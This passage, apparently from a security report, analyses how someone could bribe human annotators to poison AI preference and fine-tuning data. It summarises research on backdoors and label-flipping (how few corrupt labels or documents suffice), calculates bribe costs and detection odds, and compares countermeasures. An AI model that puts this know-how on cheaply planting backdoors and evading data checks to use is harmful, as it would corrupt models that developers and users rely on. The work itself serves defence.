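Buyers have begun to test whether each supplier's data improves a model, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't. This should catch worthless data, but it would probably miss a few planted labels in a large batch of good ones, because the batch would still improve the model.

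The people who choose suppliers may also be corrupt. Huxiu reports that some suppliers privately promise shares or a cut of the revenue to people who influence purchasing at AI companies. Someone with a hidden stake in a supplier has a reason to overlook its bad labels, including any that an outsider paid for.

Poor document security can undermine all of these checks. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports on a Business Insider investigation that found 85 Google Docs from Scale's projects open to anyone with the link. The documents contained internal instructions and training data, and outsiders could edit some of them. If an outsider changed the instructions unnoticed, honest annotators could produce bad labels without being bribed. They would agree with one another and give consistent answers, and a reviewer working from the same instructions would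 approve their work.

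## How many workers and labels an adversary would have to buy

Planted labels that get past a vendor's checks are useful to a buyer only if there are enough of them to change the model. Researchers have deliberately corrupted training data to find out how many that takes. Their results range from less than 1 percent of the labels to half of them, largely because they assumed attackers with very different powers. Some attackers could only choose between two ready-made answers, which is all that many annotators can do. Others could write the text or pick which labels to corrupt.

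### The 0.5 percent figure

An early and influential experiment appears in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023). The aim was to give a chatbot a backdoor that would make it comply with harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr corrupted 212 of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in a public Anthropic dataset, or 0.5 percent, and trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on the result. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

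A clean reward model scored the safer of two answers higher 73 percent of the time. A corrupted model did so about 42 percent of the time when its backdoor was active. Otherwise it was as accurate as the clean model, so an ordinary test would have missed the change.

Most of this damage didn't reach the chatbot. After RLHF, chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters had the backdoor only if at least 5 percent of the comparisons were corrupt, ten times the share that caused the damage. A backdoor limited to one harmful topic needed 3 percent. Rando and Tramèr suspect that RLHF resists small amounts of corruption because it already has to work despite disagreement among honest annotators.

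Many annotators couldn't have done even this. In that dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and ranked the two answers, and the experiment corrupted both the prompt and the ranking. It also assumed that nobody checked the labels. Someone who only ranks answers to other people's prompts has much less power, so neither percentage applies to them.

### What an annotator could do by choosing the worse answer

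The attacker studied by Wu and colleagues could only reverse preferences, but reversing 0.3 percent of the labels worked almost every time against a safety reward model with 7 billion parameters. It also affected the chatbot trained with that reward model. The defences they tried didn't help in this case. In simulated robots, video games and product recommendations, the attack often needed 1 to 10 percent of the labels.

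But their attacker could choose which labels to reverse, while an annotator gets whatever the vendor assigns. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, measured how much this choice matters in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. To plant a backdoor, an attacker needed 0.5 percent of the labels when using a trained copy of the model to select them, and 4 to 5 percent when selecting at random.

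The most useful labels also differed from model to model. Those for Llama 2 had almost nothing in common with those for the two other models in the study. So a buyer who didn't know which model the labels were for couldn't choose them well, even with some control over who labels what.

Another of their tests, which involved no backdoor, is closest to the case of a bribed annotator who can't edit prompts. Reversing a carefully selected 25 percent of the labels made a 7-billion-parameter model about as harmful as reversing a random 50 percent. Because annotators are assigned items at random, an adversary who bribes them would need the larger share to do the same harm.

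The difference between 0.5 percent and 50 percent probably arises because honest labels contradict some kinds of planted labels and not others. Honest annotators never see the input that activates a backdoor, so none of their labels counteract it. If the buyer wants the chatbot to become generally more harmful, or more favourable about a war, honest annotators are labelling the same kind of question, and their labels contradict the planted ones.

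Some general changes are easier to make. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, a study for the AAAI 2026 conference, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) tried to make chatbots long-winded. Reversing 5 percent of the labels made answers 25 to 163 percent longer, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers then calculated how to get a similar effect with fewer reversals, and reduced the number by 8 to 30 percent. Where the reduction was largest, the answers lengthened less. On a dataset with only 3,820 comparisons, the method didn't reduce the number of reversals at all.

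This attacker also needed to see the whole labelled dataset. Length may be an unusually easy target, because almost any two answers differ in length, so almost any comparison can help. Few comparisons will involve a particular war or brand of shoes.

Some goals may be out of reach altogether. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, proved for a simplified form of DPO that the number of reversals must be at least

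G / 2β,

where G measures how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from the attacker's goal, and β is a training setting. Doubling the pull doubles this minimum. Meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee success, because an attacker who can only reverse existing comparisons may not find a combination that pushes the model in the right direction. If none of the comparisons mentions the buyer's brand of shoes, bribing every annotator on the project might not help.

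Developers can also make reversals less effective without finding out who made them. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), the same three researchers remove the comparisons that would do the most damage if reversed, or give them less weight. This loses some information from honest labels. Removal helps most against an attacker who targets those comparisons, so it would do less against bribed annotators who are assigned comparisons at random.

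### Whether a fixed number of examples is enough

Poisoning a huge dataset takes many more labels if the attacker must corrupt a fixed percentage of it rather than a fixed number of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) and found that a fixed number can be enough when the attacker writes the text.

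Training on 250 corrupt documents gave models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. One hundred documents weren't enough at any size. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning, a later stage in which developers train an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor in these tests made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of corrupt examples again mattered much more than their share, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later ones.

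This is worrying for annotation jobs that involve writing, because someone who writes ten examples a day could produce 250 in five working weeks. A buyer might need to bribe only one person. Souly and colleagues mention that adversaries could infiltrate the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, but add that the feasibility of this is less well studied than that of tampering with the web.

When annotators only rank answers, the share of malicious labels probably matters more than their number. In the earlier example, 150 reversed votes had much less effect among 40,000 than among 400. The formula from Yang and colleagues is consistent with this, since the combined influence of honest labels normally grows with their number.

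Some jobs fall in between, because the worker writes the prompts and rates the answers but doesn't write the answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, tested this kind of attack with an ordinary chatbot user as the assumed attacker. The attack corrupted 200 of 2,000 pieces of feedback to teach a 7-billion-parameter model false facts about an invented animal. In multiple-choice questions, the model picked the false statement 5 percent of the time before training and 51 to 65 percent of the time afterward.

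But when the researchers asked the model open questions about the animal, it answered much as before. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were corrupt, it gave false answers only 16 percent of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce, appearing in 60 percent of the model's solutions after only 200 corrupt examples. When the researchers used DPO instead of their main training method, the false animal facts appeared in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open ones. A buyer presumably cares about what the chatbot tells people, so the multiple-choice results make this kind of attack look more useful than it is.

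The models in most of these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards, but larger models don't seem safer. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), a study led by FAR.AI, fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 5,000 texts, of which 25 to 100 were harmful or biased. Larger models generally learned the bad behaviour faster, though in Google's Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed more resistant.

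Models of similar size can also respond very differently to the same poisoned data. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, altered 3 percent of a preference dataset to try to make 21 models mention a chosen company or political topic when a backdoor was active. On average, mentions rose by 82 percentage points in one model with 14 billion parameters and by less than one point in another with 9 billion. This attack also required edited text, but if the effects of ratings are as unpredictable, identical labels could work for one buyer and fail for another.

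### From labels to workers

Suppose a vendor assigns items at random to 1,000 annotators who all do the same amount of work. A share f of them take bribes and always give the answer the buyer wants. If each item gets one label, the buyer controls a share f of the labels, so controlling 0.5 percent of the labels takes five annotators. On a dataset the size of Rando and Tramèr's, each annotator would label about 43 comparisons, and five of them would supply the 212 labels.

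If three annotators label each item and the vendor keeps the majority's answer, the buyer needs at least two of the three. The chance of that is

3f²(1 − f) + f³.

The first term covers the three ways in which exactly two of them can be bribed workers, and the second covers all three. Setting the total to 0.005 gives f of about 4.1 percent, or 41 workers. With a majority of five, the buyer needs at least three, and the chance is

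10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵.

This reaches 0.005 when f is about 8.3 percent, or 83 workers. The table gives the number of bribed workers for larger shares too.

| Share of final labels the buyer controls | One label per item | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 5 | 41 | 83 |
| 5 percent | 50 | 135 | 189 |
| 25 percent | 250 | 326 | 359 |

Taking the majority vote of three workers protects best against the smallest attacks. It multiplies the number of workers an adversary must bribe by eight when the adversary wants to control 0.5 percent of the labels, but by only 1.3 when the adversary wants to control 25 percent.

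The assumption behind these numbers, that honest annotators always vote against the buyer, is far too optimistic. Suppose each of them picks the better answer 85 percent of the time, so that any two agree about 75 percent of the time. Three honest annotators get about 6 percent of items wrong by majority vote. If one of the three is bribed, the group gets 28 percent wrong, because the other two must both choose the better answer to outvote the bribed one.

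A single bribed worker can therefore often change the result. Raising the share of wrong final labels by half a percentage point takes only about 6 bribed workers when each item gets one label, 8 when a majority of three decides, and 11 when a majority of five decides. Majority voting protects well when the right answer is obvious but poorly when people disagree.

Equal workloads are also unrealistic. If the busiest tenth of the workforce did half the work, each of those 100 people would supply 0.5 percent of the labels, and the buyer might need only one of them.

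Random assignment matters most when a buyer wants to change the labels on one subject. In the earlier example, three-quarters of annotators preferred a frank answer to a flattering one. If each item gets one label, the buyer would have to bribe just over a third of the people rating the subject to choose flattery every time to reverse that result. That is about 334 people if the vendor spreads the subject across all 1,000 annotators, but only four if ten specialists rate it.

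An adversary may still find it hard to recruit four out of ten specialists. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being willing, there would be about a 1 percent chance that at least four were. A higher offer might persuade others, but the adversary would still have only ten specialists to recruit from.

### The chance that somebody reports it

Every approach to a worker is also a chance for that worker to tell the vendor. If each approach independently has a 2 percent chance of leading to a report, the chance of at least one report after n approaches is

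1 − 0.98ⁿ.

This gives about 10 percent for 5 workers, 56 percent for 41 and 81 percent for 83, if everyone accepts. Refusals raise these percentages because the buyer then has to approach more people.

| Bribed workers needed | Everyone accepts | One in two accepts | One in ten accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 percent | 18 percent | 64 percent |
| 41 | 56 percent | 81 percent | Over 99 percent |
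| 83 | 81 percent | 97 percent | Over 99 percent |

In the bottom right-hand corner, the buyer has to approach 830 of the 1,000 annotators and can expect about 17 reports. The 2 percent reporting rate is a guess. At the 9 percent implied by the rates in an earlier example, fifty approaches would almost certainly produce at least one report.

The figure of five workers also assumes that they mislabel every item they're given, and workers who did that would soon be caught. Suppose each planted label has a 5 percent chance of exposing the worker, perhaps because the item is a gold question, and that the vendor discards all the labels of anyone it catches. The table shows three ways of planting about 212 labels, with one label per item and workers who each have $480 of job rent to lose.

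| Bribed workers | Planted labels each | Chance that each worker is caught | Total cost of bribes | Planted labels that survive | Chance of a report if everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 88 percent | $2,100 | 24 | 10 percent |
| 53 | 4 | 19 percent | $4,700 | 173 | 66 percent |
| 212 | 1 | 5 percent | $5,100 | 201 | 99 percent |

The small group keeps the secret, but most of its labels don't reach the training data. Nearly all of the large group's labels do, but somebody will probably report the offer. No arrangement in the table costs much more than $5,000.

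### Paying only for decisive votes

A buyer facing a majority vote might hope to avoid paying all those workers. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can sometimes buy a committee's decision for almost nothing by offering more for votes that turn out to be decisive.

Suppose a committee of three is voting on a proposal that would cost each member $1,000. An outsider promises every member who votes for it $1,001 if that vote decides the result and $1 if it doesn't. A member whose vote is decisive loses $1,000 by supporting the proposal but receives $1,001, while any other member receives $1 without changing the result. Either way, voting for the proposal leaves the member $1 better off than voting against it.

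So all three vote for it. No single vote is decisive, so the outsider pays $3 in total, and each member loses $1,000. The outsider never has to make the large payment, but the members must believe that the outsider would.

Three annotators who label the same item resemble a small committee, except that the buyer can't see their votes and so can't tell whose was decisive. The annotators may not know either, so if the bribe depended on casting the decisive vote, they couldn't tell whether the buyer owed them $1 or $1,001.

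Random assignment is also a problem for the buyer, because the scheme's low cost depends on everyone on the committee receiving the offer and voting the same way. If 41 of 1,000 workers are bribed, a bribed worker who labels an item with two others has only an 8 percent chance that at least one of them is also bribed. To fill most of these three-person groups with bribed workers, the buyer would have to approach most of the workforce. With a 2 percent chance of each approach being reported, the buyer could expect up to 20 reports.

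The members of this committee also care only about the result, while annotators worry about their own jobs. The $24 bribe in the original example compensates a worker for the risk of being dismissed over their own label, whether or not that label decides the result. Conditional payments might reduce guilt about harming the model, but they don't remove that risk. Dal Bó considers voters who care about their own votes as well as the outcome, and such voters are harder to buy.

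A corrupt team leader could remove some of these obstacles by seeing the votes and deciding who labels what.

### Money, secrecy or reliability

Cost is unlikely to stop a determined buyer. Bribing 500 annotators at $24 each would cost $12,000, about what the sailor Jinchao Wei received for spying. The real cost would be higher, but a government that pays saboteurs across Europe could afford several times $12,000.

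A buyer who wanted to make a chatbot generally more harmful, without using a backdoor or choosing which labels to corrupt, might have to bribe half the workforce, and nobody could make that many offers secretly. A buyer can reduce the risk of being reported by choosing a smaller target, such as a subject that only a few specialists cover. An anonymous buyer may also not care much about a report that doesn't identify them.

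Reliability is harder to achieve and is probably the tightest limit for most buyers. The attackers who needed the fewest labels could write text or use the model itself to select labels. Someone bribing annotators to rank answers usually can't do either, may not know which model the labels are for, and can't tell in advance how the labels will affect that model. Offering more money solves none of these problems. Bribing more people might, but it would also make the scheme harder to keep secret.

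An adversary would do much better to bribe an annotator who writes training examples. The adversary could specify the text, and a few hundred examples might be enough. One annotator could write them all, with no other annotators to outvote them and no other accomplices to give them away.

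## Which countermeasures raise the price, and at what cost

The annotator in the baseline example earns $200 a month, including $80 of job rent, and has a bribe price of $24. Doubling the pay raises that price to $84, increasing the detection probability from 5 to 50 percent raises it to $240, and doing both raises it to $840. These numbers only illustrate the formula, but based on them, a vendor should probably improve its checks before it relies on pay.

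They also leave out each measure's drawbacks and who bears them. Some measures cost the vendor money, while others reduce workers' income or privacy. Several also give a buyer something new to attack.

### Higher pay and longer contracts

Raising pay is an expensive way to deter bribery. Doubling an annotator's pay costs the vendor $1,200 over six months and adds $60 to the bribe price. At a 5 percent detection probability, any raise costs the vendor $20 for every dollar it adds to that price. The vendor also has to give the raise to everyone, while the buyer pays only the workers who accept. Doubling the pay of 1,000 annotators would cost the vendor $1.2 million, but it would add only $2,460 to the costs of a buyer who needed 41 of them, as in the majority-of-three example.

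A raise makes more sense for a few people whose work could do a lot of harm. Doubling the pay of 50 people who write grading checklists would cost $60,000 over six months. If the vendor also checked their work well enough to catch half of the writers who took bribes, each bribe would cost at least $840.

Annotators' financial hardship is a better reason to raise their pay than preventing bribery. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores companies on their working conditions, gave the vendor Appen's office in the Philippines 4 out of 10. Data workers there earned about $278 a month, above the local minimum wage, but 57 percent of the 129 who answered a survey worried most or all of the time about covering their living costs.

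Longer contracts are cheaper, as long as the vendor has enough work. If the annotator expects to stay for twelve months instead of six, the bribe price doubles to $48 at the same monthly pay. But if the vendor promises a year's work and loses its client halfway through, it would owe the annotator up to $1,200 for six months without work.

Vendors have mostly left that risk with the workers. Nearly half of the Appen workers in the survey had worked there for at least three years, but none had a permanent contract. When a client has too few tasks, Appen puts people on "mandatory time off" without pay. Managers told Fairwork that this usually lasts no more than a week, but one worker described waiting for months. In a separate assessment, Fairwork (2025) lowered Sama's score from 5 to 3 and found a similar practice there, which workers called being "benched".

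Unpaid gaps make bribery cheaper. If the baseline annotator spends one of the six months waiting for work, with no other income, the total rent falls from $480 to $280 and the bribe price from $24 to $14.

### Holding back pay until the end

Becker and Stigler proposed a way to keep officials honest up to their last day. A new official would pay an entrance fee, earn a little extra each year in place of interest, and get the fee back as a pension on retirement. Anyone dismissed for corruption would forfeit it.

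A vendor could imitate this by holding back $20 of the annotator's $200 each month and paying out the $120 at the end of six months. This doesn't change the bribe price on the first day, because a worker dismissed then would lose the same total either way. Halfway through, the price is $15 instead of $12. On the last day it is $6 instead of zero, or $60 if the detection probability is 50 percent.

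Withholding pay shifts risk onto people who can't bear it. An annotator who borrows to replace the first $20 withheld, at 20 percent interest a month, will owe about $50 by the time the vendor pays. The vendor would also have a reason to invent faults so it can keep the money.

Annotators already have some experience of losing pay for work they have done. In Arets's interview *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, Ephantus Kanyugi, one of the association's founders, said the platform Remotasks could reject a job because of one badly labelled image and pay nothing for the hours he had spent on it. If the baseline annotator expects to receive only half of the withheld $120, the job is worth $60 less and the bribe price on the first day drops to $21. Resentment could lower the price further by making cheating feel less wrong.

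A bonus on top of normal pay avoids most of these problems. At 5 percent detection, promising $120 to everyone who finishes the project honestly adds $6 to the bribe price throughout the project. An independent body could hold the money so that the vendor would gain nothing by accusing annotators. But a completion bonus is still a kind of raise, and it costs the vendor the same $20 for each dollar it adds to the bribe price.

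### Dividing up the work

Spreading work on a subject across more annotators can force a buyer to make more offers without adding much to wages. In the earlier example, bribing four specialists out of ten was enough to reverse a three-to-one preference for frank answers. If the vendor randomly assigns the same subject among 100 qualified people, the buyer must bribe 34. If half of the people approached accept, and each approach has a 2 percent chance of leading to a report, the chance of at least one report rises from 15 to 75 percent.

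This works only if 100 people know the subject well enough to label it. It also shows the developer's confidential guidelines to ten times as many people, so anyone who wants to buy secrets has more sellers to choose from.

Limiting how many labels one person can supply also raises the number of bribes a buyer needs, but it can badly hurt the busiest workers. If a tenth of the workforce does half the work, each of those people does five times the average. Capping them at the average would take away 80 percent of their income, and probably all of their job rent. A separate limit for each subject is better, because the vendor can move workers who reach it to other subjects.

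Majority votes don't protect against bribed workers who write examples or checklists. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend requiring several people to approve any change to a training dataset. If one worker in ten would take a bribe and the vendor picks the second person at random, both would take one in only one case in a hundred. An honest approver might still miss a well-written bad example, and reviewing every change takes time.

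Developers can also move safety-critical work to a separate team. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires dedicated environments for developing and tuning models, and limits each person's access to what they need. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing work on data filters so that no single insider understands all of them. They warn that this lowers productivity and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system.

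Using a smaller, better-paid and more closely checked team can make bribery more expensive but also easier to keep secret. Suppose a vendor moves a sensitive subject from 1,000 annotators to 50, doubles their pay and raises the detection probability to 50 percent. A buyer who needs a third of the team then has to spend about $14,300 on 17 people, compared with about $8,000 for 334 of the original annotators. But with so few offers, the chance of a report falls from over 99 percent to 29 percent if everyone accepts.

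Developers could also drop the most influential comparisons, as Yang and colleagues propose, without accusing anyone. But they have to guess the maximum number of reversed labels, and if they guess too high, they discard honest judgements for no benefit.

### Records of who labelled what

A developer that discovers a strange bias in its model would want to remove every label from the account responsible and retrain, which requires a record of who produced each label and when. ETSI's standard requires an audit trail for datasets and recommends documenting where training data came from, including human feedback. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from an American research programme on hidden backdoors, also calls for continuous checks on where data comes from, though it focuses mainly on data from the web.

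Some of these checks can't detect bribery. A hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, shows only whether data has changed since it left its source, according to guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published with agencies from seven other countries. A bribed annotator's label would pass, because nobody altered it after the annotator submitted it. The agencies say that methods for tracking every change to a dataset are still in development.

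If good records let the vendor trace planted labels months later, and this raises the probability of detection from 5 to 10 percent, the bribe price rises from $24 to $48. Records raise the price less if the worker has already left or if someone else was using the account.

The records would be valuable to a buyer. In the earlier example, a buyer had to approach about 1,800 people on a large platform to recruit one annotator on the right project. With a list of who works on that project, the buyer would need to approach only ten. Developers can reduce this danger by storing only a code for each worker and leaving the names with the vendor, but vendors get hacked too. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reports that attackers reached the vendor Mercor through a poisoned update to open-source software.

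### Making it safe to report an offer

A reward for reporting may be the cheapest way to raise the bribe price. Suppose the vendor pays $100 to any annotator who reports an offer. An annotator who takes the bribe then gives up $100 as well as risking the job, so the price rises from $24 to $124. Raising the price by the same $100 through wages would require the vendor to spend $2,000 on every annotator, assuming a 5 percent chance of detection, whereas the vendor pays the reward only when somebody reports.

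Workers could invent offers to collect the reward. A hundred dollars is half a month's pay, and two friends could easily fake a message from a stranger. The vendor could pay less, or pay only for reports with some supporting evidence, but an honest worker may have nothing to show except the message. No study seems to have examined how annotators would respond to such a reward.

Fear of retaliation could cancel out the reward. If annotators think there is a 20 percent chance that they will lose their job for reporting, the expected loss is $96, which reduces the value of the reward to $4. Convincing them that they are safe would then do almost as much good as the reward itself.

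Having a formal complaints channel doesn't achieve this. Sama had a whistleblowing system, but workers told Fairwork they feared that complaining would hurt their chances of getting another contract. Sama didn't approve a company-wide survey, so Fairwork found the 32 workers it interviewed through unions, researchers and social media, and they may have been unusually critical. Sama promised that complaints wouldn't affect contract renewals, but that matters less now that the company is winding down. At Appen, one annotator said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining.

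It also matters who receives the report, because a worker may not want to tell a team leader who could be taking bribes too. Anthropic describes three main channels for its employees to report AI safety concerns, but an annotator in Nairobi usually works for a vendor. In *Human Capital* (Kinyua 2026), the president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association recalls that workers who had gone a month without pay had nobody to report it to. Workers in that position are unlikely to know where to report a bribe.

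A worker association could receive reports and pass them to the developer without naming the worker, even if the vendor preferred to keep quiet. But Kanyugi told Arets that most members of the Kenyan association hide their membership because they fear the platforms, and that its founders had paid for everything themselves. Vendors would have to stop frightening workers away from associations before the vendors could benefit from them.

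Strict confidentiality agreements may discourage reports as well, though there seems to be no direct evidence from annotators. An agreement that forbids workers to discuss a project with anyone could make them afraid to show a briber's message to the police, an association or the developer. But secrecy also makes it harder for bribers to find the right annotators. A written exception for reporting suspected bribery would keep most of that benefit. Developers would have to make vendors pass this exception on to annotators, because an agreement like Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) is with a contracting company, not each annotator.

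Better reporting helps most when a buyer needs only a few people. A buyer who needs four specialists has to approach eight if half of those approached accept. If the chance that each approach leads to a report rises from 2 to 10 percent, the chance of at least one report rises from 15 to 57 percent.

### Vetting workers, moving the work or automating it

Vendors use background checks to keep out people who would take a bribe. Suppose five of every 100 applicants would accept one, and a check rejects two of those five along with a tenth of the honest applicants. The vendor turns away nine or ten honest people, and a buyer can still bribe the other three for $24 each.

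Vetting also creates records, such as those of debts or old convictions, that a buyer could use to decide whom to approach and how to threaten them. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling* reports claims that Mercor illegally shared applicants' background checks with partners and monitored contractors' computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

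Removing annotators because of their answers has a different drawback, since it can shift the ratings. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A filter like this can change a model as much as some attacks do, so an attacker has reason to bribe whoever sets it.

Moving the work to a richer country raises the bribe price roughly in line with wages. The median American data worker earns about $1,885 a month for 29 paid hours a week. If 40 percent of that is rent, as in the baseline, the bribe price is about $226. The vendor's wage bill would be more than nine times as large, but a government could still easily afford the bribe. Legal penalties in American courts might raise the price a little more. Annotators in Nairobi would lose their income, and the developer would lose people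 who know the languages and places its model has to handle.

Bringing annotation in-house puts the contracts, names and activity logs in one company, which makes investigation easier. It also gives annotators more to sell, because they know which model they are training and may be able to see unreleased answers. Banerjee and Aarne consider insider attacks moderately likely, noting that insiders already have access and know where the monitoring is weak.

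AI graders remove many of the people a buyer could bribe, but they repeat their own mistakes and still need people to write their checklists. The Australian guidance describes how a model can wrongly treat part of its data as an instruction, so text hidden in an answer might cause the grader to approve it. The guidance also recommends real data over generated data, because generation can introduce biases.

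A compromised model could also pass its faults to the next one. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on "subliminal learning", in which a model with some trait generates harmless-looking data unrelated to that trait. A second model trained on the data picks up the trait, but only if both models started from the same base model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers record which model generated each example and be especially careful with data from the model they are training.

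Announcing the switch to AI creates a short-term risk, because annotators who expect a model to replace them next month have a bribe price of only $4 and may also have a new grievance.

### Testing the data and the finished model

Filters that are too weak for web data could work well against a bribed annotator. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that someone poisoning the web could defeat a filter that catches 99.9 percent of corrupt text by publishing 1,000 times as much, which would still be a tiny share of a large model's training data. An annotator who writes ten examples a day would need 25,000 working days to get 250 corrupt ones past the same filter. Even a filter that caught 90 percent would raise the time from 25 days to 250, and the rejected examples would point to the person who wrote them.

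Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check their late-stage training data, which includes annotators' work, less thoroughly than data from the web. If so, filtering the late-stage data better might be a cheap improvement. But they also cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the corrupt examples even after being told exactly how the attack worked.

Testing the finished model can catch what the filters miss. A developer can find a broad political bias by asking about the subject many times. It is harder to decide what a neutral answer would be, and to remove the bias without making the model worse. Banerjee and Aarne don't expect this kind of questioning to find most backdoors. Examining the model's internal workings sometimes finds them, but it costs more.

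The Australian guidance suggests training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. A developer could leave out one vendor's labels at a time and see whether answers on sensitive subjects change. Repeatedly retraining a very large model would be too expensive, but small reward models might be enough to find a suspicious vendor. A difference wouldn't prove bribery, because a vendor's annotators may honestly have different tastes.

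These tests work mainly by lowering what the labels are worth to a buyer. In the earlier shoe example, a test that caught half of the successful attempts would reduce their value from $500 to $250. The tests also work against infiltrators and hacked accounts, and they don't require watching annotators. But nobody tests for every brand of shoes, so the tests are unlikely to catch an attempt whose goal is obscure enough.

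### Where security and workers' interests conflict

Close monitoring is hard on workers and may add little security. Some Appen projects counted only "tool time", which stopped after two minutes without activity. One worker told Fairwork that annotators asked colleagues to click their mouse while they went to the toilet. If honest workers could fool the system that easily, a bribed one could too.

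Sama ended screen monitoring in 2023. Appen turned it off on most projects in November 2024 and stopped using the software altogether in March 2025, after talking to Fairwork. Both companies probably lost little protection against bribery. If monitoring had raised the probability of detection from 5 to 6 percent, it would have added $4.80 to the bribe price, and a little resentment among annotators could cancel that out. Strict monitoring might even make honest labels worse, if working conditions affect them as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes.

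Treating annotators fairly can also raise the bribe price. In an earlier example, wrongly dismissing 3 percent of honest annotators lowered the price from $24 to $9.60. If an appeals process cut wrongful dismissals to 1 percent without reinstating bribed workers, the price would rise to $19.20. Appen now lets workers appeal against both dismissals and quality audits, but they have only five working days to contest a dismissal.

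Secrecy about clients is a harder case. Kinyua wants to know whom she is working for and what the technology will do. Naming the developer would help people trying to buy malicious labels, but a vendor could still explain what a project is for and what harm bad labels might do. It could also warn annotators that a "market researcher" who pays for particular ratings is offering a bribe. That might make people more reluctant to accept if they would otherwise see no harm in it. It wouldn't stop everyone, just as similar training didn't stop the sailor Jinchao Wei.

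### What the rules required in 2026

Security rules in 2026 mostly covered poisoned data in general and rarely addressed annotators. European countries had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard nationally. The standard requires developers to investigate outside suppliers and give staff security training suited to their jobs, but only recommends encouraging employees to report risks. It has no specific provisions for annotators.

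The Australian guidance, updated in March 2026, goes further down the supply chain. It advises organisations to identify subcontractors, put security requirements in contracts, and test outside data on isolated systems before using it. Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) similarly urges companies to "Know Your Supplier". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) summarises an American warning that outsiders can manipulate crowdsourced datasets. None of this advice includes checking whether an annotator can safely report a bribe.

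American defence contractors face stricter rules. A law reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* requires the Pentagon to develop an AI security framework that covers data poisoning and insider threats. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) adds that the framework must include continuous monitoring and incident reporting procedures. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*, the Pentagon must then make its AI contractors comply. But the section on insiders refers to the Pentagon's own workforce, so a vendor's annotators would probably come under the supply chain rules.

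Developers publish little about what they demand from vendors. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that it trained its Claude 4 models partly on data from unnamed labelling services and paid contractors. ConductAtlas' *Crowd Worker Welfare and Procurement Standards* reports that Anthropic's contracts require data-work platforms to provide fair pay and safe conditions wherever the workers live. An AI model wrote that summary and nobody checked it, so it is weak evidence. Fairwork offers certification to companies that put its labour standards into their supplier contracts.

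Contracts could also require vendors to report every confirmed bribe to the police. In the earlier example with a legal penalty, such reporting raised the price from $34 to $74. Vendors would be reluctant, since they might expect clients to pause work with them, as Meta did with Mercor after the breach. A developer could promise not to drop a vendor that reports a bribe promptly. This would also protect honest annotators' jobs and make it safer for them to speak up.

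### The measures compared

The prices below come from the invented baseline of $24 unless the table gives another starting point.

| Measure | What it changes | Evidence | Main cost or new weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling pay | Job rent; price rises to $84 | Mixed results among officials | $1,200 per worker over six months |
| Twelve-month contracts | Expected stay; price rises to $48 | Indirect, from Indian officials | Idle workers if a client leaves |
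| Completion bonus of $120 | Loss on dismissal, even on the last day; price rises by $6 | Theory | Withholding normal wages instead would hurt poor workers |
| Catching half of bribed workers | Detection; price rises to $240 | Audits reduced theft from roads, but preferences are harder to check | Reviewers' time and false accusations |
| Spreading out sensitive subjects | Workers needed and chance of a report | Calculation only | Less expertise; more people see secrets |
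| Records of each label | Detection and removal of bad labels | Standards recommend them; untested against bribery | A list of targets for buyers |
| $100 reward and safe reporting | Chance of a report; price rises to $124 | Untested; many workers fear retaliation | Invented offers |
| Reporting bribes to the police | Legal penalty; price rises from $34 to $74 | No known prosecution of an annotator | Vendors may lose clients |
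| Background checks | Share of workers who would accept | Weak | Lost privacy; honest people rejected |
| Labelling in a richer country | Job rent and legal penalty; price rises to about $226 | Well-paid staff have also taken bribes | Wages more than nine times as high |
| AI labels | Number of people to bribe | Developers use them widely; effect on bribery unknown | Repeated errors; corrupt checklists or models |
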